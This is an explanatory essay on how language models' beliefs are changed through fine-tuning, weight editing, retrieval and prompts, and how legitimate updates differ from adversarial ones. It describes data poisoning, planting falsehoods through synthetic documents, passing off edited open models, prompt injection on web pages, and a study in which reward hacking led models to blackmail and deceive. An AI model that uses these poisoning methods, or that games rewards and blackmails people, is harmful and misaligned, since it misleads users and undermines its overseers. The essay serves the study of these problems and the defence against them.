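# How an AI should tell legitimate belief updates from adversarial ones

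## What a model's beliefs are and the four ways they get changed

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. People use it to answer questions, write and carry out tasks. The model stops learning at a date called the training cutoff, after which it falls behind events, and it keeps the mistakes it picked up from its training text. Developers have therefore built several ways to give a finished model new facts. Anyone who wants the model to repeat a falsehood can try the same methods. A true report of last week's election result and a fabricated one arrive in the same form, as a string of text or a change to the numbers inside the model. Researchers who work on belief updating study how a model, or the people who run it, can tell changes that deserve acceptance from those that someone planted to mislead.

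### What counts as a belief

Philosophers use "belief" for an attitude toward a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one person may doubt what another believes, and that on a common account the believer's mind in some sense contains the belief. A reader who learns that garden snails are hermaphrodites, for example, gains a new representation of that fact. Whether a language model contains anything similar is disputed. *Are language models rational?* (2024) offers a short argument that it does. Many models can name the capital of France, so people naturally take them to know it, and since knowing something involves believing it, the models have beliefs. The argument depends heavily on the first step, and the paper also considers the obvious objection that a model might predict text reliably without representing the world the text describes.

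Most experimental work avoids this dispute by defining belief in terms of behaviour. A model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true across questions, tasks and challenges. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use the word in this behavioural sense in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, preferred "factual belief" to "knowledge" because it is the weaker term. On a traditional view, knowledge has to be true and justified, whereas a belief can be false.

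Suppose someone has tried to convince a model that cakes bake at 450°F, when recipes normally call for 350°F. If the model answers a direct question with 450°F but writes 350°F into the code for a smart oven, it has learned a reply that can hardly be called a belief. Researchers therefore look for agreement among many answers. *Task Matters* (2025) uses a strict test, counting a claim as a model's belief only if the model takes the same side under every variation of the prompt and rejects the alternatives. This gives a lower bound on what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, must establish what a model believes before counting a statement as a lie. It also relies on answers that agree across related questions, and larger models passed its consistency checks more often.

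Small early models were often inconsistent. Hase and colleagues tested models of about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and found that they gave the same answer to a rephrased question 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another. The models' answers were consistent with simple entailments, such as "a viper is a vertebrate" implying "a viper has a brain", in 85.6% of cases, but with the contrapositives of those entailments in only 16.5%.

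The best evidence that the word now earns its place comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions that all depended on one unknown fact. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision, some for a bet at stated odds. They then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief, and that each yes-or-no decision *j* followed the rule

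logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*)

where the logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The slope βⱼ has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the matching action more likely, and αⱼ and βⱼ together fix the level of belief at which the model switches from one action to the other. On new cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. If the answers had no common core, one number could not do this. For highly capable models it ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and for weaker models it did much worse. The study covers one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts, which leaves out a good deal of what models do, but within those limits "belief" predicts behaviour.

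Other researchers look inside the network. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the model's behaviour draws on it. Researchers often use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to detect a property such as truth. Behavioural tests and probes together measure belief depth, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training.

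All of these definitions face the difficulty that a model may have no settled view of its own. Models learn from text by many authors, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, consider the possibility that a model simulates whichever author suits the occasion. An update might then change what one simulated author believes but not what the others believe. Later training that rewards truthful and consistent answers pushes a model toward a single set of claims, though nobody knows how far.

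### Weights and context

A model answers using two sources of information, its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they hold what researchers call parametric knowledge. The context is the text the model can read while it answers: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents that software has added. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) distinguishes the two kinds of knowledge by when the model acquires them, with parametric knowledge coming from pre-training and contextual knowledge from what the model sees as it runs. All users of a model share its weights, while the context usually belongs to one conversation.

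This makes it ambiguous whose belief is in question. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, which is a set of weights, from the instance, which is those weights plus a particular context. They had two models reason several times about the same case, then repeatedly asked each resulting instance for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning was in the instance's context. So two instances of one model can hold somewhat different beliefs before anyone has shown them new evidence. Beliefs inferred from one instance still partly predicted the other's.

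Researchers use the term knowledge conflict for cases where a model's context contradicts the knowledge in its weights. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) separates the two influences by asking each question with no context, with a correct passage and with a wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 267 of the questions correctly without context. Given a wrong passage on those questions, it kept the right answer 12% of the time, gave a wrong one about 20% of the time and declined to answer in the remaining cases, roughly two thirds. The passage greatly changed the model's behaviour but not its weights, and the model answered correctly again when the passage was removed.

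### One false claim, four channels

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the 450°F claim to compare three ways of implanting a falsehood: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit of the weights, and further training on invented documents. A web page that the model looks up would be a fourth. These four channels for changing a model's beliefs are open to different people and leave different evidence.

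| Channel | Where the cake claim sits | Who can write to it | Is the model running? | How long the change lasts | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | In training documents, then in the weights | Whoever runs the training; indirectly, anyone whose text gets into the data | No | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | The training files, if anyone kept them; shifts in the model's internal activity |
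| Knowledge editing | In a small part of the weights | Anyone who can alter a copy of the weights | No | Until someone reverses the edit or replaces the model | A difference from the original weights; little that a user would notice |
| Retrieval | On a web page or in a document store | Anyone who can publish where the search looks | Not when the writer plants the page; yes when the page reaches the context | As long as the page stays up and the search returns it | The page itself, and any log of what the search fetched |
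| In-context claim | In the system prompt or a message | The operator, the user, and any program whose output enters the conversation | Yes | Until the conversation ends, unless software saves the text and inserts it again | A transcript, which need not show who composed the text |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model on extra examples, in small steps that make those examples more probable. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on many generated documents that all assume the chosen claim is true. A second language model invented types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then wrote and revised the documents. The fine-tuned model learned from 40,000 of these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. It learned to predict text in which bakers set their ovens to 450°F, without ever being instructed to believe anything.

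The person who trains a model on a falsehood may not be the person who wrote it. Data poisoning means planting material in training data or a document store to change what a model says or does. For example, someone could fill baking forums with the false 450°F claim before a developer collects those forums for training. The developer's staff would then train the model on the claim without knowing it had been planted.

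An investigator can sometimes tell what a model learned in fine-tuning without seeing the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran the same unrelated web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, then subtracted one set of internal activations from the other. For a model trained on false baking facts, the difference decoded into words such as "culinary". They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. It identified the broad subject in 91% of cases, against 39% for an agent that could only question the models. The method needs a copy of the earlier model, and it depends on the training data being narrow. In tests on three small models, the agents could not do this reliably when the training data contained as much ordinary text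 as false documents, which is the proportion Slocum and colleagues used in their recipe.

Knowledge editing changes a stored fact by a targeted alteration of the weights. The editor supplies a subject and a new ending, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking is" leads to 450°F where it used to lead to 350°F, and an algorithm works out which numbers to change. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the cost with that of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning needs hundreds or thousands of examples to change a fact, and most editing methods need one. ROME, a well-known method, alters a single matrix in one layer of the network. Another, called MEND, can change ten facts in a model of seven billion parameters in under seven seconds, once someone has trained the auxiliary network it relies on. (Youssef and colleagues also count some methods that merely place the new fact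 in the context. Those belong with in-context claims, since the weights stay as they were.)

Editing requires access to the weights, so only the developer or someone who has broken into its systems can edit a closed commercial model, but anyone can edit an open one. Youssef and colleagues describe how a person could download an open model, edit it, and upload the result under a similar name to platforms that do not check what the uploader claims to have changed. The edited model runs at the same speed and is no larger. An investigator with the original file could compare the two and find the altered weights, but someone who only chats with the model cannot make that comparison.

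An edit also comes without a source, evidence or surrounding conversation. In an example from Hase and colleagues, an edit moves the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, to London, and the editing method receives only a prompt and a desired ending. People who hear a surprising claim can ask who is making it, but an edited model never receives a claim it could question. The algorithm alters the weights while the model is idle, and the next time the model runs, it gives a different answer.

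With retrieval, software fetches outside documents and places them in the model's context before it answers. Someone can introduce the cake claim this way just by publishing it on a recipe site that the search will find. The false claim then appears in every conversation where the search returns that page, until the page is taken down. Retrieval is easier to investigate than a change to the weights because investigators can read the page. Retrieved pages also often disagree for honest reasons. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* shows that a web search can return contradictory passages even for realistic, unambiguous questions, so a page that contradicts the others is weak evidence of an attack.

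A retrieved page may also contain instructions. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a model reads so that the model obeys them as if they came from its user or operator. A page that gives 450°F as the standard temperature makes a false claim, and if it also includes a hidden instruction for any AI system to recommend 450°F and leave out the source, it contains an injection as well. False claims and injections can work together, but they need different defences, because a model could refuse every instruction it finds on web pages and still accept the false temperature.

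An in-context claim is one that somebody puts into the conversation or the system prompt. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. Such a claim does not change the model's weights and normally disappears when the conversation ends, though it can persist for many turns before then. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tracks whether models recover after giving a right answer and then adopting a false one under pressure. It tests starting a new conversation as one remedy, with the caution that this removes several influences at once and so cannot show which was responsible.

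The trace that remains is the transcript, which records the words reliably but is less reliable about where they came from. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) compares two workflows that leave identical transcripts, so an observer who has only the transcript cannot tell them apart. In one, a person works out some claims and asks a model to polish them. In the other, an earlier model call produces both the claims and the request, and the person pastes them in. Similarly, if a user copied a message about oven temperatures in good faith from somebody else's prank, the transcript would not show where the message came from.

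Text in a prompt can have some of the force of a weight update. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put facts the model had never seen into the tag, which anyone with access to the prompt could do. On simple questions, the share of answers that acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on ten thousand facts. Material can also move between channels in a more ordinary way, when a web page retrieved by a search today ends up in a later model's training data.

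### Permitted and true

None of the four channels is dishonest in itself, so knowing the channel is not enough to decide whether to accept an update. It also matters whether the person behind the change had the right to make it and whether its content is true. An authorised update is one made or approved by someone entitled to make it, whatever its content. An adversarial update comes from someone who is not entitled to make it and who aims to mislead the model or its users.

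The easiest case is an authorised correction that is true. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) gives the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Even when the context gives the dates of all three Argentine victories, the model may answer that Argentina has won twice. A company that supplies such a passage to its own assistant is using retrieval as intended, and the model is at fault if it doesn't accept the correction.

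An authorised update can also be deliberately false. Developers implant falsehoods to keep a model from recognising a test, or to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors. The 450°F cake claim was an authorised update when Slocum and colleagues trained it into their own copy of an open model, but it would be an attack if someone planted it on a forum to poison training data.

Strangers are often right. Suppose a bakery's assistant retrieves a recipe page that misprints a temperature as 450°F, and a reader has pointed out the mistake in the comments. Nobody gave that reader authority over the assistant's beliefs, but the correction is true, and a customer would be better off if the assistant took notice of it.

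The remaining case is the planted lie, which is neither authorised nor true. Youssef and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers used editing methods to insert medical misinformation, including the claim that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19. An outsider who did the same to a popular open model and passed it off as an improved version would be making a fully adversarial update.

People who call an update "legitimate" may mean that someone permitted it or that it is true. The World Cup correction and the garlic cure are classified the same way under either meaning. The classification changes for the developer's deliberate falsehood, which is permitted but false, and for the reader's comment about the misprint, which is true but not permitted. Updates can also be false by accident. A bakery employee who mistypes the temperature in the system prompt has made an authorised update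 that is false, and a customer who sincerely passes on a bad recipe is unauthorised and wrong without being an adversary. Hase and colleagues point out that evaluations of model editing do not separate the settings in which a model should defer to a requested change from those in which it should reject one. They argue that the problem has no definite solution until someone specifies which is wanted.

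There are four main views on how to decide which updates to allow. The first is that a model should test a claim against what it already knows and accept what fits. The second is that it should rely mainly on how reliable the source is, so that a baking textbook counts for more than an anonymous comment. Existing models already respond to both considerations to some degree. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's prior support for an answer and the answer's claimed provenance (the origin stated in the text) each affected whether the model adopted it. Some people hold a third view, that a model should trust only authenticated provenance, because anyone can type a false origin. Authenticated provenance rests on something the text's writer cannot forge, such as a cryptographic signature. The fourth view is that the people who guard the training data and the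 weights should decide, rather than the model.

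## How firmly a false claim takes hold through each channel

A planted claim does the most damage when a model applies it to tasks the attacker never mentioned and maintains it when challenged. A true correction isn't much use either unless the model does both. Slocum and colleagues tested for both behaviors by giving the same model the same false facts through prompting, knowledge editing and fine-tuning.

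### Twenty-four false facts

They implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model. They sorted the 24 facts into four classes by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Class | Number of facts | Example | What the model knew already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science and history that contradict the claim |
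| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Before the training cutoff | 5 | In August 2022 Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution | Reports of what really happened |
| After the training cutoff | 5 | The US government never put its April 2025 tariffs into effect | Nothing about the event |

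The claim that cakes bake at 450°F counts as egregious. In its full version, professional bakers also use frozen butter and pour vinegar, olive oil and boiling water into the batter. Every fact came with a background story like this, which spent several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true, including evidence for it and some of its consequences. Without a story, a model that had learned an inverse-cube law of gravity would have no settled answer to obvious questions, such as whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

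All three methods used the same story. For prompting, the researchers used the most convincing of their 20 system prompts. For knowledge editing, they chose AlphaEdit, which changes one layer of the network and is designed to leave other stored facts unchanged. AlphaEdit can only attach a new ending to a subject, so they broke the story into single sentences and made an edit for each.

Fine-tuning took the most work. The 40,000 invented documents averaged about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or 20 million in total, and cost roughly $80 per fact to generate. A model trained on these documents alone tended to bring up its new fact in unrelated conversations. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this, as did starting each invented document with a fixed tag that the model read but did not learn to produce. The model learned to write about the fact after seeing the tag,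 so in normal use, without the tag, it kept the belief but raised the subject less often.

Fewer documents could be enough for the more plausible false claims. False answers typically began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while more documents kept strengthening the model's belief in the egregious claims. One of these was the invented claim that programmers write "ignore below" in their code and reviewers obey it. After training on 40,000 different documents, the model supported this claim in 80% of its answers to open-ended questions. When the researchers kept the amount of training the same but repeated 2,000 documents, the figure fell to 50%.

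### Applying the claim

Slocum and colleagues tested how widely a model used its new fact by giving it three kinds of problem. The first kind were practical tasks, such as writing the program for a smart oven. The second concerned direct consequences of the fact, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs. The third asked for a rough estimate of a quantity several steps removed from the fact, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the world or the true one. The researchers excluded answers too ambiguous to classify.

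Prompting and fine-tuning both did well on these tests, except with egregious facts, and editing did badly. One of the subtle false facts was that traders unconsciously set prices according to ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, a discovery credited to a fictitious Dr. Elena Marconi. The researchers asked each model whether a finance degree should include more psychology. The prompted and fine-tuned models both recommended it and cited Marconi's research, while the edited model weighed the two options without mentioning Fibonacci. Some fine-tuned beliefs also affected answers on distant topics. The model with the false law of gravity, for example, changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Models trained on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

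Prompting predictably works here, since the model has the whole story in its context whenever it answers. Editing fails because of how AlphaEdit links the model's internal representation of a subject to the new ending. In a long sentence, that representation picks up material from the surrounding words, which makes the link unreliable, but when the sentence is short, the model cannot connect it to the rest of the story. Making many differently worded edits for each claim did not help.

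With fine-tuning, the variety of the documents mattered a great deal. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the story did about as well on direct questions as models trained on 40,000 documents of different kinds, but they used the claim much less in tasks and estimates. A textbook, a news article and a repair manual each connect the claim to different things the model already knows, which paraphrases of one story don't do.

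### Keeping the claim under challenge

The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the models' false beliefs. In one test, they used the system prompt to warn the model, "You were just finetuned on something false," and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the error in a passage that asserted the false claim it had been taught. The hardest test was a four-turn debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and tried to change the model's mind.

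The false story about the Kansas abortion vote took firmer hold through fine-tuning than through prompting. It said the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, when about 59% of voters had rejected it. After the warning, the prompted model immediately answered that voters had defeated the amendment, while the fine-tuned model repeated that it had passed. In the debate, Claude argued that such a narrow win could hardly have brought in an abortion ban at once. The fine-tuned model answered with details from its training documents, including high turnout in rural counties and continuing court cases. The prompted model defended the story for a while, then admitted that its account was inconsistent.

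A false story given in a prompt leaves the true one in the model's weights. The model reasons from the false story as long as nobody questions it. When told to rely on what it really knows, the model falls back on its weights and answers that the amendment failed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same instruction leads the model back to the false story. When the model abandoned prompted claims, Slocum and colleagues likewise took this as a sign that its underlying belief had never changed.

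Longer reasoning did not help the fine-tuned models either. The researchers tested six of the false facts on Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before it answers. They told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of these consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one case the model noted that 350°F was the common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Since 1,200 tokens is only about two pages of text, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model worked on a problem for hours. Qwen may also not have been trained to question its stored facts, and a model with such training might do better. In families of open models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models held the false beliefs at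 least as strongly as the smaller ones.

Egregious facts were the exception throughout. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. When models saw the true and false stories side by side, they seldom chose the false one if it was egregious. Adding the claim to the system prompt of a model that had already trained on it made matters worse for these facts. The researchers could partly predict which claims would take hold from the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training, which accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. A model's existing knowledge therefore gives it some resistance even to fine-tuning, but mainly against claims that few people would believe.

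Retrieval had a surprisingly strong effect. The researchers staged a web search that gave the fine-tuned model a detailed account of the truth. This weakened its false belief, learned from 40,000 documents, far more than argument had. When they gave the original model a search result containing the false story, it often accepted that story over the true fact it had learned in ordinary training. For most kinds of fact, the two effects were about equally strong. Of the ways they tried of placing a story in the context, a search result had the most influence, followed by statements from users and then a system prompt.

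### A model trained to believe its prompt

The models in these experiments had not been specially trained to accept the claims in their system prompts. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained Qwen3-8B to believe whatever was written in a special tag, so that they could study many false beliefs without fine-tuning a new model for each.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 10,000 false facts, on subjects from astronomy to video games, and other models wrote the documents. The training adjusted the model only for how well it predicted each document, so the tag before the document was often the best clue to what came next. With thousands of unrelated facts, the model could improve by learning a general habit of treating the tag's contents as true. The researchers also included some true facts to keep the tag from becoming a sign of falsehood. They used ordinary questions with an empty tag, an irrelevant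 tag or no tag, which taught the model to answer normally when the tag had no bearing on the subject.

An answer counted as belief only if the model did not mention the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, most of the rise from 9% to 86% came with the first 100 training facts, which brought the rate to 65%. Each tenfold increase in facts then added about ten percentage points. These figures may be somewhat high, because an appendix analysis that explicitly excludes answers citing the prompt gives about 54% after 100 facts and 76% after 4,000. The test facts behind all these figures came from the same bank as the training facts. On false statements from two public datasets, belief rose from about 16% after 100 facts to about 60% after 4,000.

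In one example, the tag stated that Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked the company's age, the model recalled this date and subtracted it from the current year. The researchers trained two other small models in the same way and showed one of them Apple's own account of its origins in Cupertino in 1976. The model invented a 2006 rebranding to explain the discrepancy.

These beliefs were weaker than the ones from ordinary fine-tuning when users challenged them. The researchers first asked about the fact, then objected that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally told the model that authoritative references stated the opposite. At the end, the original model still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%, while models fine-tuned on a single fact did so more often still. The tag also worked less well for egregious facts and for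 events after the training cutoff, which the model knew nothing about and for which it tended to name the prompt as its source.

Training of this kind makes it harder to separate the effects of the context from those of the weights. The false statement about Apple is still in the context, where someone can delete it, but the model's readiness to believe it is in the weights. How much a model trusts its prompt is a result of training, and someone with access to the weights can increase that trust without adding any particular falsehood.

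Users also lose a warning. When the original model went along with a false fact in the tag, it almost always mentioned the source, which a reader could then check. The trained model often presents the claim as its own knowledge.

The method did have one advantage over fine-tuning a separate model for each fact, because it caused a smaller rise in belief in other invented things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 1% probability of being real, compared with 12% for the model trained on the tag and 34% for models fine-tuned on one false fact. Confidence in real things hardly changed. Training on thousands of confident documents about one falsehood seems to make a model more likely to accept others.

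### Belief or compliance

A language model might answer questions as if an implanted fact were true without believing it. To check, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning, while the fine-tuned model did well on both. They also put the models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. On subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave up the falsehood much more often than the fine-tuned one. If the fine-tuned model had only been pretending, it should also have given up the falsehood when the stakes rose.

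In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model did not believe the facts. Labelling the training documents as false had a much smaller effect and weakened belief only in the egregious claims. A model can therefore learn to act out a claim without believing it, and these tests could detect the difference.

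The researchers dropped ambiguous answers, so a rate of 80% means 80% of the answers that took a side. High scores on events after the cutoff mean little, because the real events were often surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the original model already tended to prefer the false version, in which they never happened. Success in debate could partly reflect how many supporting details a model has learned. That would still count as belief under a behavioural definition, but the debate would then test preparation as well as conviction.

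The measures become less trustworthy when someone trains a model to score well on them. Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for answers that acted on the fact in the tag and never mentioned the tag. The model then held out against both objections in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. But the researchers warn that it may have learned to stop mentioning its source without believing the fact any more than before. In one run with poorly chosen settings, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and scored a belief rate of 100%.

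The researchers also tested a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on the tag but before any reinforcement learning, it acted on the false facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. The researchers concluded that most of this behavior was obedience to the tag. Probes and similar tools for examining the network's internals provide a separate check, but their results are mixed.

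### What happens in later training

A model can also pass the behavioural tests and then fail to draw on its new belief when it learns something else. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found this in a study of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model learning to write code might end its program before the tests can run. Models that learn such tricks sometimes start to behave badly in other ways too, such as deceiving users. Earlier researchers had found that they could prevent this spread by telling the model during training that exploiting the flaws is acceptable in this case.

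Jose and Stastny tested whether an implanted belief could have the same effect in advance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The documents totaled 200 million tokens, ten times what Slocum and colleagues had used for each fact. The belief appeared to take hold. The model spoke well of reward hacking, kept to this view in debate, and approved of its own hacks more than the original model did.

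They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded hacking. Afterwards they scored its general misconduct by averaging ten measures, including whether it would blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that had learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in different runs without the documents, and between 0.37 and 0.55 with them. The simple instruction during training kept misconduct close to the level of models that had never hacked.

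The documents had done some harm before this training began, raising the score on the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9. They also changed what the model learned afterwards. With that scenario left out, learning to hack raised the average score by 0.134 in the model given the documents and by 0.033 in the one without them.

Documents can steer later learning in some cases. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny fine-tuned the model on 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems which exploit flaws also tend to judge actions by their consequences. The original model did not strongly associate the two. After the model learned to exploit flaws, it judged actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but, at this scale, cannot break one that a model has already learned from a vast amount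 of ordinary text. This is a hypothesis based on one model and one set of programming problems, and they allow that a larger or better collection of documents might break an existing association.

The finding does not overturn the results on oven temperatures and Kansas voters, because Jose and Stastny implanted a judgment about conduct, while Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims. The documents also changed the model's expressed opinions as intended, and only lacked control over what it learned next. Even so, a developer who checked this authorised update with questions, practical tasks and debates would have concluded that it had worked.

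## The view that a model should test a claim against what it already knows

According to the first of the four views, a model should check a claim for inconsistencies with what it already knows and accept only what fits. A large language model has learned from far more text than any attacker could rewrite. If someone claims that cakes bake at 450°F, the model can compare the claim with thousands of recipes, what it knows about how sugar browns, and the temperature ranges in oven manuals. True statements about ovens agree with one another because they all describe the same ovens. A liar has to invent that agreement and usually leaves an inconsistency that the model can find.

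A model can test a claim against what it already knows without knowing who made it, so the test works on an anonymous web page, and an attacker cannot get past it just by impersonating a trusted source. The results on implanted facts also give the test some support, since the claims that conflicted most with what the model had already learned took hold least.

However, a model can compare a claim with what it knows only while it is running. Fine-tuning and editing change the weights without this comparison, so in those cases the view depends on whether training itself favors true claims over false ones.

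### Whether training favours the truth

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small networks from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a network that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a network of 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%, measured against every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, networks of all four sizes in the main test gave the correct solution at most 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

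The same contrast appeared in networks of up to 3 billion parameters and, less clearly, with Wikipedia paragraphs where Krestnikov had replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Networks trained on equal amounts of the real and altered text did not prefer the real version. Networks did prefer the truth to one false rule of a different kind, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

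These networks are much smaller than commercial models, and their training data contained true and false statements equally often, whereas ordinary training text contains many more recipes at 350°F than at 450°F. In the experiments, when the consistent false rule appeared four times as often as the correct one, the networks preferred it in 90% of comparisons. So a commercial model may give the right oven temperature for a cake more because correct recipes are common than because the false ones contradict each other.

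### What accepting a claim commits a model to

For decades, philosophers have studied belief revision, or how to fit new information into existing beliefs. Hase and colleagues argue that model editing is the same problem and has inherited its difficulties. In the classical theory, which dates from 1985, a rational agent keeps its beliefs consistent. When new information contradicts them, the agent gives up the beliefs that explain least and carry the least information, but there is no accepted rule for identifying those beliefs. The classical theory also treats every claim as either believed or not, so Hase and colleagues use Bayesian theory, which allows degrees of belief, as their standard.

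Under the Bayesian standard, how much an observation should count depends on background beliefs, as the raven paradox shows. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple is some evidence that ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many unobserved objects the observer thinks there are. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A model may reject a true claim because it reasons badly or because it reasons well from a mistaken background belief, and an evaluator who looks only at the answer cannot tell which.

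Other claims leave it unclear what else should change. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers disagree about how to rank such possibilities. The problem is worse for the most drastic claims. Accepting that the moon is made of cheese would mean deciding, for example, whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. One serious contradiction is enough to reject a claim, but accepting it means revising every belief it contradicts, and nobody can list all the revisions for a claim like this.

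Tracing a claim's consequences also takes computation. Hase and colleagues point out that people stop thinking about a puzzling observation after a while, and that this is rational. A model working on a task has to stop somewhere too, and it may stop before it reaches the contradiction that would expose a lie.

Hase and colleagues measured how much changing one of a language model's beliefs changes its others. They built an artificial world of about 100,000 facts based on Wikidata, a public database. Some facts made others more likely; for example, a person's place of education affected the odds of various occupations. They trained an 83-million-parameter language model on sentences about this world, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate the correct probabilities after each change to a belief.

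The edited language model always gave the new answer when asked about the edited fact. When the edit should also have changed a connected fact, the model answered the question about that fact correctly 1% of the time. One edit changed where a woman had studied to San Salvador University, which in this world made "politician" her most likely occupation, but the model did not switch to that answer. It also did not come to accept as true the sentence stating that she had studied there.

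The researchers used a small model and only one editing method, and they expect that a larger model might do better. The result still poses a problem for the view, because a model that can hold a new fact alongside beliefs that no longer fit it may miss conflicts between a claim and what it already knows. Fine-tuning on varied documents has wide-ranging effects, which shows that a model can better connect a new fact to its other beliefs, though the documents themselves supplied many of those connections.

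### The arithmetic of a doubtful source

Bayes' rule makes "fits with what the model knows" precise. The model's existing knowledge gives the claim a prior probability, and a report from some source then raises or lowers it. Let *r* be the source's reliability, meaning the probability that it reports the truth. Let *v* be the probability that the source, when it is wrong, proposes this particular claim and not some other false one. If the claim is true, the source reports it with probability *r*. If the claim is false, the source has to be wrong and also has to choose this falsehood, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*v*. The report multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two:

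posterior odds = prior odds × *r* / ((1 − *r*)*v*)

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* gives the same rule in logarithms, as its benchmark for a rational model.

Suppose a model gives a 2% probability to the claim that an unfamiliar cake bakes at 450°F. A recipe site that is right 90% of the time gives this temperature. The site's errors are spread evenly over ten temperatures, so *v*, the chance that an error gives 450°F, is 0.1. The prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. The site's report multiplies them by 0.9/(0.1 × 0.1), which is 90. The new odds are about 1.84, and the probability is about 0.65.

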